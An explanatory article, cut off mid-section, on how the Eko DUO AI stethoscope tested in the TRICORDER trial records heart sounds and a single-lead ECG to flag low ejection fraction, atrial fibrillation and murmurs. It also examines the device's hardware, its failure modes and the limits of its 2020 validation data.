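# How the AI stethoscope in the January 2026 Lancet trial detects heart disease

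## The three heart conditions and the tests that confirm them

The Eko DUO, a digital stethoscope from the Californian company Eko Health, takes 15 seconds to record heart sounds and a single-lead ECG, a trace of the heart's electrical activity along one direction. Software checks the recordings for weak pumping by the heart's main chamber, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and the murmurs of valve disease. Imperial College London tested the device in TRICORDER, a trial published in The Lancet in January 2026 that involved 205 British general practices with more than 1.5 million registered patients. In the college's own account, *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Medcalf reports that practices with the device did not find significantly more heart failure overall than practices without it, mainly because many doctors did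 not use it consistently.

### Heart failure and ejection fraction

The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, which collect blood, and two lower chambers, the ventricles, which pump it out. The right ventricle supplies the lungs and the left ventricle supplies the rest of the body. Heart failure means the symptoms and signs, such as breathlessness and swollen ankles, that appear when the heart no longer does this work properly. Almost 1 million people in the UK have the diagnosis, and there are 200,000 new cases a year, with an average age at diagnosis of 76. These figures come from *Chronic heart failure in adults* (2018), a guideline that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes for the National Health Service (NHS) and last updated in September 2025.

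Doctors sort heart failure by ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A ventricle that holds 120 ml when full and pumps out 72 ml has an ejection fraction of 60%, which is normal, since a healthy ventricle never empties completely. If it pumps out only 42 ml, the ejection fraction is 35%. NICE calls an ejection fraction of 40% or less "reduced", 41% to 49% "mildly reduced", and 50% or more "preserved". In heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, the ventricle still squeezes well enough, but it is typically stiff, and pressure inside it rises as it fills.

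This matters for the Eko DUO because its heart failure algorithm checks only for an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Estimates of how many patients this leaves out vary. Zakeri and Nabeebaccus (2026), in *Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction (HFpEF)*, put the preserved form at around half of all cases. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025), in the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, call the reduced form the most common, and Fuat (2026), in *Heart failure*, puts it at about 63% of diagnosed patients in England. These figures conflict less than they seem to because doctors often fail to recognise the preserved form, so it presumably makes up a smaller share of diagnosed patients than of all patients. Even on Fuat's estimate, a flawless detector of low ejection fraction would miss more than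 a third of people with diagnosed heart failure.

Conversely, the software can correctly detect a weak left ventricle in someone who does not (yet) have heart failure. Heart failure by definition causes symptoms, but a person can have a weak left ventricle for some time without noticing anything.

Late diagnosis delays effective treatment. For patients with a reduced ejection fraction, NICE recommends four types of medicine together, citing evidence that adding the newest, an SGLT2 inhibitor, to the older ones reduces deaths and hospital admissions. Treatments for the preserved form mainly prevent admissions, as Zakeri and Nabeebaccus point out, although patients with either form have similarly poor outcomes.

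*Health inequalities and trends in heart failure diagnosis in primary care* (Lawson, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of outcomes after a late diagnosis. It followed 412,173 new cases of heart failure in English records from 2000 to 2021. Among patients from 2015 to 2019, those diagnosed during an unplanned hospital admission died at 2.58 times the rate of other patients over the following year, after adjustment for age, other illnesses, medicines and other factors. Not all of that difference is due to delay, because people who arrive at hospital as emergencies are sicker to begin with and general practice records capture severity poorly. Earlier diagnosis would therefore probably save fewer lives than the ratio suggests.

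### Atrial fibrillation

In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting, and the heartbeat becomes irregular. Blood that lingers in the atria can clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Wijesurendra, Pessoa-Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)*, report that the condition raises the risk of stroke fivefold. They also report that anticoagulants, medicines that hinder clotting, cut that risk by about two thirds in patients with other risk factors. Many people with atrial fibrillation feel no symptoms. In a quarter of patients who have a stroke linked to atrial fibrillation, doctors discover the condition only when the patient comes to hospital with the stroke.

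The evidence for screening for atrial fibrillation is weaker than one would expect. The condition often comes and goes, and a short recording detects it only if it is present at that moment. Wijesurendra and colleagues describe three trials with a total of about 65,000 participants aged 65 or over. In these trials, a 30-second single-lead ECG during ordinary care, twice as long as the Eko DUO's recording, led to no more new diagnoses after a year than usual care did.

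Longer monitoring finds more cases of atrial fibrillation, at least at first. In the British REHEARSE-AF trial, people who recorded their own ECG twice a week for a year had nearly four times as many new diagnoses as the comparison group (3.8% against 1.0%). After about four years the totals were 43 and 31, and the difference was no longer statistically significant because usual care had found many of the remaining cases.

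Treatment also may not benefit everyone with silent atrial fibrillation. In two trials of patients whose pacemakers or similar implants had detected brief episodes, anticoagulants prevented some strokes but caused enough major bleeding to make the net benefit borderline. This finding probably doesn't apply well to patients diagnosed using a stethoscope. Someone whose atrial fibrillation shows up in a random 15 seconds is likely to have it much of the time, and Wijesurendra and colleagues cite evidence that stroke risk is higher in people who spend more time in the abnormal rhythm. Still, the UK National Screening Committee advised against systematic screening in 2019.

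A clinician confirms atrial fibrillation by reading an ECG, usually a standard twelve-lead one, which shows the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles. The human check matters because electrical noise can look like atrial fibrillation and lead to needless anticoagulation. *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* notes this risk for rhythms that devices detect.

### Valve disease

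Four valves keep blood moving in one direction through the heart. A valve can narrow (stenosis) or leak (regurgitation). Either fault makes the flow turbulent, which produces a sound called a murmur. People with healthy hearts can also have murmurs. Doctors call a murmur structural if a heart defect causes it and innocent otherwise.

*Management of Echocardiography Requests* (Chambers, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the British Heart Valve Society, projects that 1.75 million people over 65 in England and Wales have moderate or severe valve disease, and that doctors have detected it in only 625,000 of them. Almost half of patients have severe symptoms by the time a team assesses them for surgery.

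The danger of that delay is clearest in aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the left ventricle. No medicine slows it, and the treatment is a new valve. For patients with severe stenosis but no symptoms, the risk of sudden death is below 1% a year. It rises to 3% or 4% in the first three months after symptoms begin, and Chambers and colleagues put it as high as 11% for patients six months into a wait for surgery. An early diagnosis lets doctors monitor the valve and act promptly when symptoms start, even if the patient doesn't need surgery right away.

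A murmur alone is weak evidence of valve disease. When doctors request a scan because they heard one, the scan shows moderate or severe valve disease in only 11% to 18% of cases. Over half of the patients scanned have no valve disease, and many have no murmur when a specialist listens.

An echocardiogram confirms valve disease. It is an ultrasound scan that shows the valves opening and closing and the blood flowing through them. It also measures ejection fraction, so it is the reference test for two of the Eko DUO's three conditions. A standard scan takes up to 45 minutes, and 155,000 people in the UK were waiting for one in early 2022. A tool that leads to more referrals could lengthen that queue unless it also prevents enough unnecessary scans.

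### One heartbeat on two traces

Each heartbeat begins with an electrical impulse in the right atrium. The impulse spreads across both atria, which produces a small bump on the ECG called the P wave and makes the atria contract. The trace stays flat while the impulse pauses briefly at the junction with the ventricles. The impulse then spreads quickly through the ventricles, which produces a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex and makes them contract. A lower, broader hump called the T wave follows as the ventricles recover electrically. In atrial fibrillation, the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals.

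A stethoscope picks up the mechanical side of the same events. Just after the QRS complex begins, the valves between the atria and the ventricles shut, making the first heart sound, the "lub". The ventricles then push blood out during systole. Around the end of the T wave, the valves at the exits of the ventricles shut, making the second sound, the "dub". The ventricles refill during diastole, the longer interval before the next "lub". *A Radar-Based Contactless System for Joint Phonocardiogram Reconstruction and Cardiac State Segmentation* uses this standard division into four segments, namely the first sound, systole, the second sound and diastole.

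Systole and diastole are normally nearly silent, so the timing of a murmur is a clue to its cause. Blood forced through a narrowed aortic valve, for example, makes noise during systole. *Synchronous Acquisition and Processing of Electro- and Phono-Cardiogram Signals* explains that an ECG alone cannot reveal such a fault, which is a reason to record sound as well. At 75 beats a minute, each cardiac cycle lasts 0.8 seconds, so a 15-second recording holds about 19 cycles.

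A doctor needs an image of the heart to measure ejection fraction, because it is a ratio of two volumes and neither trace shows it.

### The British route to a heart failure diagnosis

A GP who suspects heart failure from a patient's symptoms and an examination orders a blood test for NT-proBNP, a natriuretic peptide, one of a family of substances that the heart releases when its walls are under strain. Under the NICE guideline, the result decides what happens next:

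| NT-proBNP, nanograms per litre | Next step |
|---|---|
| Below 400 | Heart failure is less likely; the GP considers other causes and asks a specialist if concern remains |
| 400 to 2,000 | Echocardiogram and specialist assessment within six weeks |
| Above 2,000 | Echocardiogram and specialist assessment within two weeks |

The specialist makes the diagnosis because the blood test alone cannot. Kidney disease, lung disease and sepsis can all raise the level, while obesity and several common heart medicines can lower it. The test also doesn't distinguish a reduced from a preserved ejection fraction. Zakeri and Nabeebaccus note that NICE uses a fairly high threshold of 400, while international guidelines use 125. The higher threshold means fewer scans in Britain but presumably more missed cases.

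The Eko DUO is used during the examination, before any of these steps. A positive result gives the GP a reason to start them but does not replace any of them.

Kelshiker and colleagues state that only 10% of patients complete the route NICE recommends on time. Lawson and colleagues looked at 80,824 people from 2015 to 2019 whose records already contained a warning sign, such as breathlessness or a prescription for a diuretic (a medicine that clears excess fluid). In the six months before diagnosis, the records showed a natriuretic peptide test for 12.5%, an echocardiogram for 19.8%, and neither test nor a specialist referral for 52.3%. The median gap between the first warning sign and the diagnosis was 35.4 months, up from 16.4 months in 2000 to 2004. Some of that gap may not be delay, because breathlessness has many causes and the first recorded episode may have been unrelated to the heart.

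Many patients therefore get their diagnosis in hospital. Kelshiker and colleagues put the share of new cases found only after an emergency admission at 70% to 80%, a figure central to their argument for the trial. Lawson and colleagues found a much lower share, 46.8% in 2015 to 2019, up from 33.9% in 2000 to 2004. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. The protocol's range draws on older English data about diagnoses that first appeared in hospital records, whereas Lawson and colleagues counted only unplanned admissions as hospital diagnoses and grouped planned admissions and outpatient clinics with general practice. Lawson and colleagues' figure is therefore the safer one for claims about emergencies.

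### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Researchers judge a test like the Eko DUO's by comparing its results with those of a reference test. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Software of this kind typically produces a score, and lowering the cut-off for a positive result raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so the test catches more true cases but also gives more false alarms.

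Patients and doctors usually want to know something else, namely how likely a flagged person is to have the condition. This is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is among the people tested:

positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people in each of two settings take a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

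| | Heart clinic, 5% have the condition | General practice, 1% have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 50 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Missed | 10 | 2 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% | 8 ÷ 107 = 7% |

The test is equally good in both columns, but a positive result is four times as likely to be correct in the clinic. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who are free of the condition, is higher in the general practice, at 99.8% compared with 98.8% in the clinic. Only 1% of the practice's patients have the condition, so a doctor who cleared all 1,000 without testing anyone would be right 99% of the time. To find 8 people with the condition, the practice would have to follow up 107.

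## What the stethoscope records, and how Eko came to build it (to 2017)

Eko originally designed the DUO mainly to monitor people who already had heart disease, rather than to screen patients in general practice. The company's first digital stethoscope had no electrodes and no diagnostic software.

### From a design class to the CORE

René Laënnec, a French physician, invented the stethoscope in 1816, when he rolled up a sheet of paper to listen to a patient's chest without pressing his ear to it. Popular Science's *A smarter stethoscope* traces Eko to a 2013 design class at the University of California, Berkeley, where Connor Landgraf was studying bioengineering. A young hospital doctor visiting the class pointed to a stethoscope and said, "I don't understand the utility of this thing." In Eko Health's slightly different account, Landgraf noticed the instrument's limits while interviewing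 cardiologists for a senior thesis. Either way, he concluded that a stethoscope takes a lifetime to master and that electronics could make it easier to use.

Landgraf founded Eko Devices, now Eko Health, with two fellow students. Medical Xpress' *Startup's digital stethoscope green-lighted by FDA* (2015) identifies them as Tyler Crouch, who studied mechanical engineering, and Jason Bellet, who studied business administration. Skydeck, the university's startup programme, supported them.

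The founders' first prototype looked nothing like a stethoscope, and it failed. They learned that doctors were fond of the stethoscopes they had bought in medical school and often kept them for their whole careers, so they designed their second device, the CORE, as an attachment for an ordinary stethoscope. With it, a doctor could switch between the natural sound and an amplified one, send the sound wirelessly to a phone, see it there as a waveform and save it to the patient's record.

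The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the CORE for sale on 28 August 2015. Innolitics' *Eko Electronic Stethoscope System* (2015) reproduces the clearance letter, which covers amplifying, filtering, storing and sharing sounds. Doctors still had to interpret the sounds themselves. Landgraf told Popular Science that the company had hardware and some phone software but "no analytics" yet. Eko's founders had noticed that heart sounds could be recognisable in the way songs are, and two founders of Shazam, an app that identifies a song from a short clip, had agreed to help them build an equivalent for heartbeats.

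### Why the DUO added electrodes

The FDA cleared the DUO on 19 May 2017, in a letter that Innolitics' *Eko Model E5 System (EME5), Eko DUO* (2017) reproduces. Eko Health calls the device the first product to combine a digital stethoscope with a single-lead ECG. O'Reilly's *DUO* describes the device more narrowly, as the first such combination with FDA clearance.

The launch publicity focused mostly on patients with known heart disease. Pennic (2017) reported in *Eko Duo Receives FDA Clearance to Market Combined Digital Stethoscope/ECG Smart Device* that doctors could prescribe the DUO for use at home, so that patients could send recordings to a specialist. The hope was to detect worsening heart disease before the patient had to be readmitted to hospital. About a quarter of American heart failure patients were readmitted within 30 days of discharge, and half within six months. Eko also expected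 doctors to use the DUO in clinics to detect irregular rhythms and murmurs, but this was the secondary market.

Landgraf gave MedCity News a more technical reason for the electrodes, saying the DUO could measure "systolic time intervals" precisely. These are the delays between electrical and mechanical events within a heartbeat. One of them, which takes both sensors to measure, runs from the start of the QRS complex to the first heart sound. A weak ventricle tends to take longer to build up the pressure that shuts the valves and makes that sound, so a longer delay can be a sign of poor pumping.

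Eko later built software that calculates this delay, as Innolitics' *Eko Analysis Software* (2020) shows. But the heart failure algorithm that British researchers tested in 2021 analysed the shape of the ECG and did not use the heart sounds. The electrodes thus proved useful for a different purpose from the one Landgraf had stressed, although Pennic reports that Eko was already developing algorithms to warn of declining heart function.

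The app also gave Eko a collection of recordings. *The State of AI in Commercial Products* (Blumenthal, 2023), a presentation by Eko's head of product, reports that it grew from about 15,000 recordings in 2017 to about 4 million in 2023. Eko describes the collection as material for developing its AI, so the stethoscopes helped supply the data for the software that later analyzed their recordings.

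Imperial College London ran the TRICORDER trial but did not invent the stethoscope. Kelshiker and colleagues name Eko Health as the manufacturer and state that the company had no part in designing, conducting, analysing or reporting the trial. Public money paid for the trial through a scheme called Invention for Innovation. The Imperial team's role was to test the device, first on 1,050 London patients who were having heart scans and then in general practice. The heart failure algorithm in the first of those studies came from the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

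### The microphone and the electrodes

The DUO is a slim bar about 12 cm long and 5 cm wide, according to *Eko DUO*, a specification sheet from the retailer Paramedic Shop. The side that touches the patient has two steel electrodes and a diaphragm, a disc that vibrates with the body's sounds. A tiny silicon microphone converts the vibrations into an electrical signal. The doctor listens through an earpiece on detachable tubing.

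Doctors handle the DUO like a conventional stethoscope, which is how Kelshiker and colleagues describe it, but it carries sound differently. In an ordinary stethoscope, air in the tube carries sound from the chest to the ears. The DUO instead plays an electronic signal through an earpiece plugged into a headphone socket. Eko Health's *DUO User Manual* warns that the sound and the ECG stop when the battery falls below 10%. The DUO therefore lacks the CORE's main concession to doctors, an acoustic mode that works without power.

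In return, the doctor gets 12 volume levels, noise reduction and a choice of filters. The "bell" filter passes low-pitched sounds, from 20 to 200 Hz (vibrations per second), and the "diaphragm" filter passes 100 to 500 Hz. The filters are named after the two sides of a traditional chestpiece, which doctors turn over to make the same choice.

The table takes its figures from two documents. Eko Health's *Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT) User Manual* (2024) specifies the recordings that the heart failure software accepts. Innolitics' *CORE 500 Digital Stethoscope* (2023), the FDA summary for a later Eko model, lists the DUO's frequency ranges for comparison.

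| | Heart sounds | ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Silicon microphone | Two dry steel electrodes, 45 to 55 mm apart |
| Frequency range | 20 to 2,000 Hz | 0.15 to 200 Hz |
| Measurements per second | 4,000 | 500 |
| Possible values of each measurement | 65,536 (16 bits) | 65,536 (16 bits) |
| Measurements in 15 seconds | 60,000 | 7,500 |

Sound has to be measured more often than an ECG signal because it changes faster. A digital recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so 4,000 measurements a second can capture sound up to 2,000 Hz. For the ECG, 500 measurements a second, or one every 2 milliseconds, are enough to trace a QRS complex, which lasts about a tenth of a second.

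The frequency ranges in the table cover whatever the device can register at all. The heart failure software requires a stethoscope to keep at least about 70% of its full sound amplitude only between 70 and 300 Hz, so very low rumbles may be fainter in a recording that still meets the specification.

### How two electrodes produce one lead

An ECG lead is the voltage between two places on the body, plotted over time. As the electrical impulse spreads through the heart muscle, it makes some parts of the body's surface slightly positive compared with others. Measuring that difference takes two electrodes, and one pair gives a single lead.

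The size of the voltage depends on the angle between the line joining the electrodes and the direction in which the impulse is travelling. As a first approximation:

voltage ∝ strength of the heart's signal × cos(angle)

If the impulse travels along the line between the electrodes, the angle is 0°, the cosine is 1 and the spike has its full height. At 60° the spike is half as tall, and at 90° it almost vanishes. Rotating the device can therefore change the trace without any change in the heart, and turning it end to end flips the trace upside down.

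Position matters as well as angle. The formula treats the heart as a small, distant source. That is fairly accurate for electrodes on the wrists and ankles, but less accurate for two electrodes 5 cm apart on the chest, where the nearest heart muscle has an outsized effect on the trace. So Eko Health tells users that each position gives a different heart sound and ECG.

Eko's heart failure software is designed for a view close to lead II of a standard ECG, which measures the voltage between the right arm and the left leg. The line between them runs diagonally down the chest, roughly the way the heart's electrical impulse usually travels, so lead II tends to show clear P waves and tall QRS complexes. Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022), in *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, recorded patients at four places on the chest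 and found the closest match to lead II at the pulmonary position. They also asked patients to hold the device with a thumb on each electrode, which gave lead I, the voltage between the two arms.

The pulmonary position is the traditional spot for listening to the pulmonary valve. Eko Health's *Best Practices for Audio Quality with the CORE* places it beside the left edge of the breastbone, between the second and third ribs. Eko's 2024 manual gives two inconsistent locations for the device, one at the upper left edge of the breastbone and the other over the chest muscle below the middle of the collarbone. On most adults, the second is several centimetres further out. For the ECG, the doctor tilts the device by about 45° so that it points towards the patient's right shoulder.

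A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the limbs and chest to record the heart's electrical activity from twelve angles, called leads. The extra leads matter most when a problem affects only part of the heart. A heart attack, for example, may alter the trace between the QRS complex and the T wave only in the leads that face the damaged muscle, and a single lead facing elsewhere can look normal. Eko Health warns that its heart failure software cannot detect heart attacks. Twelve leads also help show where an abnormal beat began, or which branch of the heart's electrical system has failed.

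One clear lead is usually enough, however, to show that the heart's rhythm is irregular, because the intervals between beats are the same from every angle. The main risk is that small P waves are hard to see on a poorly angled trace, which makes it harder to tell atrial fibrillation from other irregular rhythms.

### One examination, from chest to phone

Before the trial began in a practice, Kelshiker and colleagues put a DUO in each consulting room, installed Eko's app on the clinicians' phones and paired every phone with every stethoscope. Clinicians had one in-person training session. They could then use the DUO instead of their usual stethoscope on any patient they chose.

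To begin the examination, the doctor switches on the DUO and opens the app. A light on the device blinks until it connects to a phone by Bluetooth, then stays lit. The doctor then presses the DUO firmly against the patient's chest at the pulmonary position. Both electrodes have to touch bare skin.

Dry skin, chest hair and body fat weaken the electrical contact. For the best trace, the DUO manual recommends washing the skin with soap and water, removing excess hair and rubbing the area vigorously. It suggests conductive gel for difficult cases. A hospital technician might do all this, but it seems unlikely to happen in a routine GP appointment.

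The app shows the ECG as one moving line and the heart sounds as another beneath it. The doctor can start recording from the phone or by pressing the DUO's button twice. The app can also start recording by itself once it detects a good signal. The patient should keep still and quiet.

Both sensors record at the same time for 15 seconds, the minimum for an automatic analysis according to Eko Health's *Take a recording with the Eko App*. But the algorithm that Bachtiger and colleagues tested used only the first 10 seconds of the ECG, probably because it was trained on hospital ECGs, which normally last 10 seconds. Eko's murmur software accepts recordings as short as 5 seconds, according to a copy of the company's instructions on Manuals+, *EKO LBL295 Murmur Analysis Software*.

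The DUO sends both signals to the phone by Bluetooth, and the phone sends them over Wi-Fi or the mobile network to Eko's cloud service. According to the FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics (2024), the service saves them as .WAV files, a format better known for music and speech. The format also works for an ECG because a .WAV file is essentially a list of measurements taken at equal intervals, as is an ECG.

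At two bytes per measurement, the sound takes up 120 kilobytes and the ECG 15 kilobytes. Both would take about 0.3 seconds to send at Eko's recommended upload speed of 4,000 kilobits a second, so even a much slower connection should be enough for a single recording.

Separate software in the cloud first checks whether each signal is clear enough to analyse. Bachtiger and colleagues report that, for the ECG check, Eko trained a neural network on recordings that people had labelled for quality and compared its results with the majority view of three cardiologists.

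Recordings that pass go on to the three algorithms:

- The atrial fibrillation algorithm uses the ECG.
- The murmur algorithm uses the heart sounds.
- The low ejection fraction algorithm used only the ECG in Bachtiger and colleagues' study. The version that the FDA cleared in 2024 also uses the heart sounds if they are clear enough.

For the first two findings, then, the DUO is two instruments in one case, and recording both signals at once mainly saves time. It also means compromising on where to place the device. The pulmonary position suits the ECG, but the murmur of a narrowed aortic valve is typically loudest on the other side of the breastbone, and the murmur of a leaking mitral valve is typically loudest lower down and further left. A doctor who suspects valve disease would do well to listen in those places too.

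The results return to the app, in under 10 seconds for the murmur software. Neither the phone nor the stethoscope stores the recording. The doctor sees a short result, such as "Normal Ejection Fraction Detected", and can look at the two traces. Eko Health tells doctors to review the traces themselves and to consider the result alongside everything else they know about the patient.

### When the signal or the connection fails

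Most faults produce no result, which is safer than a false "normal". The table draws on Eko's manuals and two of its help pages, *Network and Wi-Fi requirements* (2023) and *DUO Troubleshooting Guide*.

| Problem | What happens |
|---|---|
| Poor ECG | The app reports "Poor ECG Signal" and gives no ejection fraction result |
| Poor heart sounds | The murmur software reports poor quality; the 2024 heart failure software continues with the ECG alone and suggests a repeat |
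| Weak Bluetooth link | The recording can fail |
| No internet connection | The app still shows live traces but cannot save or analyse them |
| DUO battery below 10% | The sound and the ECG stop |

A doctor can usually fix a poor signal by pressing harder, moving the device slightly or applying gel. The phone's charger also interferes with the ECG, so Eko advises against using the DUO while the phone is charging. It also recommends keeping the device at least 2 metres from Wi-Fi routers, which may be difficult in a small consulting room.

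The quality check also makes mistakes. In Eko Health's own test, about 80% of ECG recordings were good, and the software recognised 91.4% of those. It rejected about one good ECG in twelve, and each rejection means the doctor has to repeat the recording. Passing a bad recording is a more worrying error, and the manual gives no rate for it.

Bachtiger and colleagues note that the algorithm they tested would interpret any ECG of adequate quality, whatever the position or angle of the device. However, the October 2023 edition of Eko Health's *Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool (ELEFT) User Manual* cautions that some angles give less accurate results. A doctor who holds the DUO straight instead of tilted could get a clean trace and no warning, but a less reliable answer. Training in the correct position therefore matters more than the device's simplicity suggests.

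The 2021 DUO manual tells doctors not to use the device on patients with pacemakers, yet 59 of the 1,050 patients in Bachtiger and colleagues' study had one. People with pacemakers are more likely than most to have a weak heart, so a doctor who follows the manual will not use the heart failure algorithm on some of the patients most likely to have the condition.

All three algorithms run in the cloud, so they can't be used during an examination without an internet connection. Kelshiker and colleagues excluded practices whose consulting rooms had Wi-Fi or mobile coverage too poor for the DUO. TRICORDER's results may therefore not apply to surgeries with bad connections, some of which are presumably in the rural areas where specialists are furthest away.

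## How the software recognises atrial fibrillation (2020 to 2025)

Atrial fibrillation shows directly on an ECG, whereas doctors need an ultrasound scan to confirm weak pumping or valve disease. Researchers can therefore judge the DUO's rhythm algorithm by comparing its results with experts' readings of the same traces.

### Uneven gaps and missing P waves

The two signs of atrial fibrillation on an ECG, missing P waves and irregular gaps between the QRS complexes, both occur because many disorganised impulses travel through the atria at once. These impulses leave at most a fine ripple where the P waves would be. Some of them pass through the junction between the atria and the ventricles at unpredictable moments, which makes the gaps uneven. The QRS complexes usually keep their normal shape because the impulses that get past the junction follow the usual path through the ventricles.

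Cardiologists call the gap between beats the R-R interval, after the R wave, the peak of the QRS complex. These invented intervals show the difference:

- Normal rhythm: 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.80 seconds
- Atrial fibrillation: 0.62, 0.95, 0.71, 1.08 and 0.66 seconds

Both sets of intervals average 0.80 seconds, or about 75 beats a minute, so heart rate alone can't distinguish them. But the normal intervals change by about 0.02 seconds from one to the next, and the others by about 0.34 seconds.

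*The Current State of Mobile Phone Apps for Monitoring Heart Rate* describes a rival device, KardiaMobile, whose software reports possible atrial fibrillation when P waves are absent and R-R intervals are irregular. In one study of 109 patients, 39 of whom were in atrial fibrillation, the device had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%.

Other heart faults can produce traces that resemble atrial fibrillation. A premature beat shortens one gap between beats and usually lengthens the next. A 15-second recording typically contains only about 18 gaps, so a few premature beats can make it look chaotic. *Enhancing Healthcare Access* notes that KardiaMobile may mistake premature beats and faults in the heart's electrical wiring for atrial fibrillation, or fail to classify them.

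### How a network learns the difference

A neural network does not need a programmer to write the rule. It learns from traces that experts have already labelled. The kind that Eko uses, a convolutional neural network, looks for local patterns with filters, which are short rows of numbers called weights. A filter slides along the ECG, and at each position the network multiplies each measurement by the matching weight and adds up the results:

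output at position t = w₁x(t) + w₂x(t+1) + … + wₖx(t+k−1)

Here x is the list of ECG measurements and k is the length of the filter. The output is large where the trace resembles the filter's shape. Later layers apply filters to these outputs, so they cover longer stretches of the recording. An early filter might respond to a steep slope, a later one to a whole QRS complex, and one later still to the spacing between several complexes. The last layer produces a score for each possible rhythm.

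The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's scores with the experts' labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers don't have to program in a definition of a P wave, but the network may learn something irrelevant, such as a kind of electrical noise common at the clinic that supplied most of the atrial fibrillation traces. Developers therefore test a network on recordings that weren't used to train it.

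All of this applies to such networks in general, but much less is public about Eko's. The 2020 FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics describes it in one line, as a neural network that uses the ECG to detect normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation. Eko's *Artificial Intelligence Validation White Paper* (2022) adds that the company's software uses convolutional networks and that Eko tested the algorithm on recordings it had not used for training. Neither document states how many layers the network has, how many recordings Eko trained it on or who labelled them. The network presumably relies on uneven gaps between heartbeats and missing P waves, but neither document shows this.

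Eko's assurance also covers only recordings, so it doesn't rule out the same patients appearing in both the training and test sets. The 2020 test had about five recordings per patient, and if other recordings from those patients had been used in training, the test would have been easier than it looked. This possibility is worth checking because the American hospital group Northwestern Medicine helped both to build the algorithms and to test them, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears AI algorithms for detecting AFib, heart murmurs*.

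### Four possible results

Eko's user manual of June 2023 lists four results for the ECG:

| Result | Meaning | What the doctor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Sinus ECG Rhythm | The beat starts in the usual place and is regular | Review the trace |
| Possible Atrial Fibrillation | The trace resembles atrial fibrillation | Arrange further diagnosis |
| Unclassified ECG | The software places the trace in neither category | If this keeps happening, check the rhythm another way |
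| Poor quality ECG | The signal is too poor to analyse | Improve skin contact or add gel, then repeat |

The software uses a separate calculation to warn of a heart rate below 50 or above 100 beats a minute. It does not identify any other arrhythmia (abnormal rhythm). News reports that credit the stethoscope with finding "irregular heart rhythms" therefore overstate what it does, as did Landgraf, Eko's co-founder, when he told Health Data Management that the company's technology identifies whether patients "have an arrhythmia in the ECG". Eko warns in the manual that a patient may have another arrhythmia, possibly a life-threatening one, that the software will not detect.

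In atrial flutter, for example, an impulse circles the atria in a steady loop, and the heartbeat can be quite regular. Like atrial fibrillation, flutter can cause strokes, and doctors often prescribe anticoagulants for it. The DUO cannot report flutter, so the best outcome is an "unclassified" result or a false alarm for atrial fibrillation that leads to a proper ECG.

Eko has explained "unclassified" in two incompatible ways. *CORE 500™ screen descriptions*, its 2023 guide to a newer stethoscope, tells users that the rhythm is abnormal but "is not AFib". *EFAST Algorithm*, its help page about newer software in which the result is called "unspecified", says the result means only that the algorithm could not categorise the recording, which does not necessarily indicate a problem. The second explanation is safer, because a doctor who relied on the first could wrongly rule out atrial fibrillation.

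### The 2020 test and the missing quarter

Eko tested the algorithm for the FDA on 732 DUO recordings from 139 adults. According to the white paper, the DUO collection came from patients at Northwestern and at a heart clinic in Los Alamitos, California. The software classified 544 recordings, or 74.3%, as either normal or atrial fibrillation. Among those, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 96.2%.

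Neither figure includes the other 188 recordings. They were probably harder than average to classify, since software tends to return no result when a trace is noisy or the rhythm is unusual.

How much this matters depends on how many of the 188 came from patients in atrial fibrillation, which the FDA summary does not include. The summary gives 93.8% to 100% as the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity, meaning the range of true values compatible with the result. The standard formulas produce that range when a test detects all of 58 cases, so there were probably 58 classified recordings with atrial fibrillation. The table shows what the sensitivity would have been if every omitted case had counted as a miss.

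| Cases among the 188 omitted recordings | Flagged ÷ all cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 ÷ 58 | 100% |
| 20, the same proportion as among the classified recordings | 58 ÷ 78 | 74% |
| 40 | 58 ÷ 98 | 59% |

Counting "unclassified" as a miss is a little harsh, because a doctor who gets no answer can repeat the recording or order a standard ECG, while a false "normal" doesn't prompt either step. But an unclassified trace is still an unsuccessful test. *Comparative analysis of 6-lead and single-lead consumer-grade electrocardiograms* counted unreadable traces as wrong answers, although there were only five.

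At five recordings per patient, the 58 recordings may also have come from only about a dozen people. Recordings from the same person tend to look alike, so the evidence is weaker than the confidence interval suggests.

The publicity left out most of this. Eko's *FDA clears AFib and heart murmur detection algorithms* advertised 99% sensitivity and 97% specificity, and MedTech Dive repeated the figures. The white paper gives them as 98.9% and 96.9% and does not mention unclassified recordings. It also compares them with published results for doctors. Cardiologists reading single-lead ECGs had a sensitivity of 71%, while GPs reading a chest lead had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 86%. These results come from different studies with different traces, so they do not show that the software is more accurate than a cardiologist. They do suggest that a GP's reading of the DUO's trace, which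 Eko treats as an essential safeguard, is a fairly weak one. A standard twelve-lead ECG, which NICE recommends for people with symptoms according to *Screening for atrial fibrillation* (2025), gives whoever checks the result much more information.

### The 2025 comparison

Five years later, Eko tested the 2020 software again, this time against its successor, EFAST (Eko Foundation Analysis Software with Transformers). A transformer is a type of neural network that can directly compare distant parts of a recording, which could plausibly help it judge whether beats are evenly spaced.

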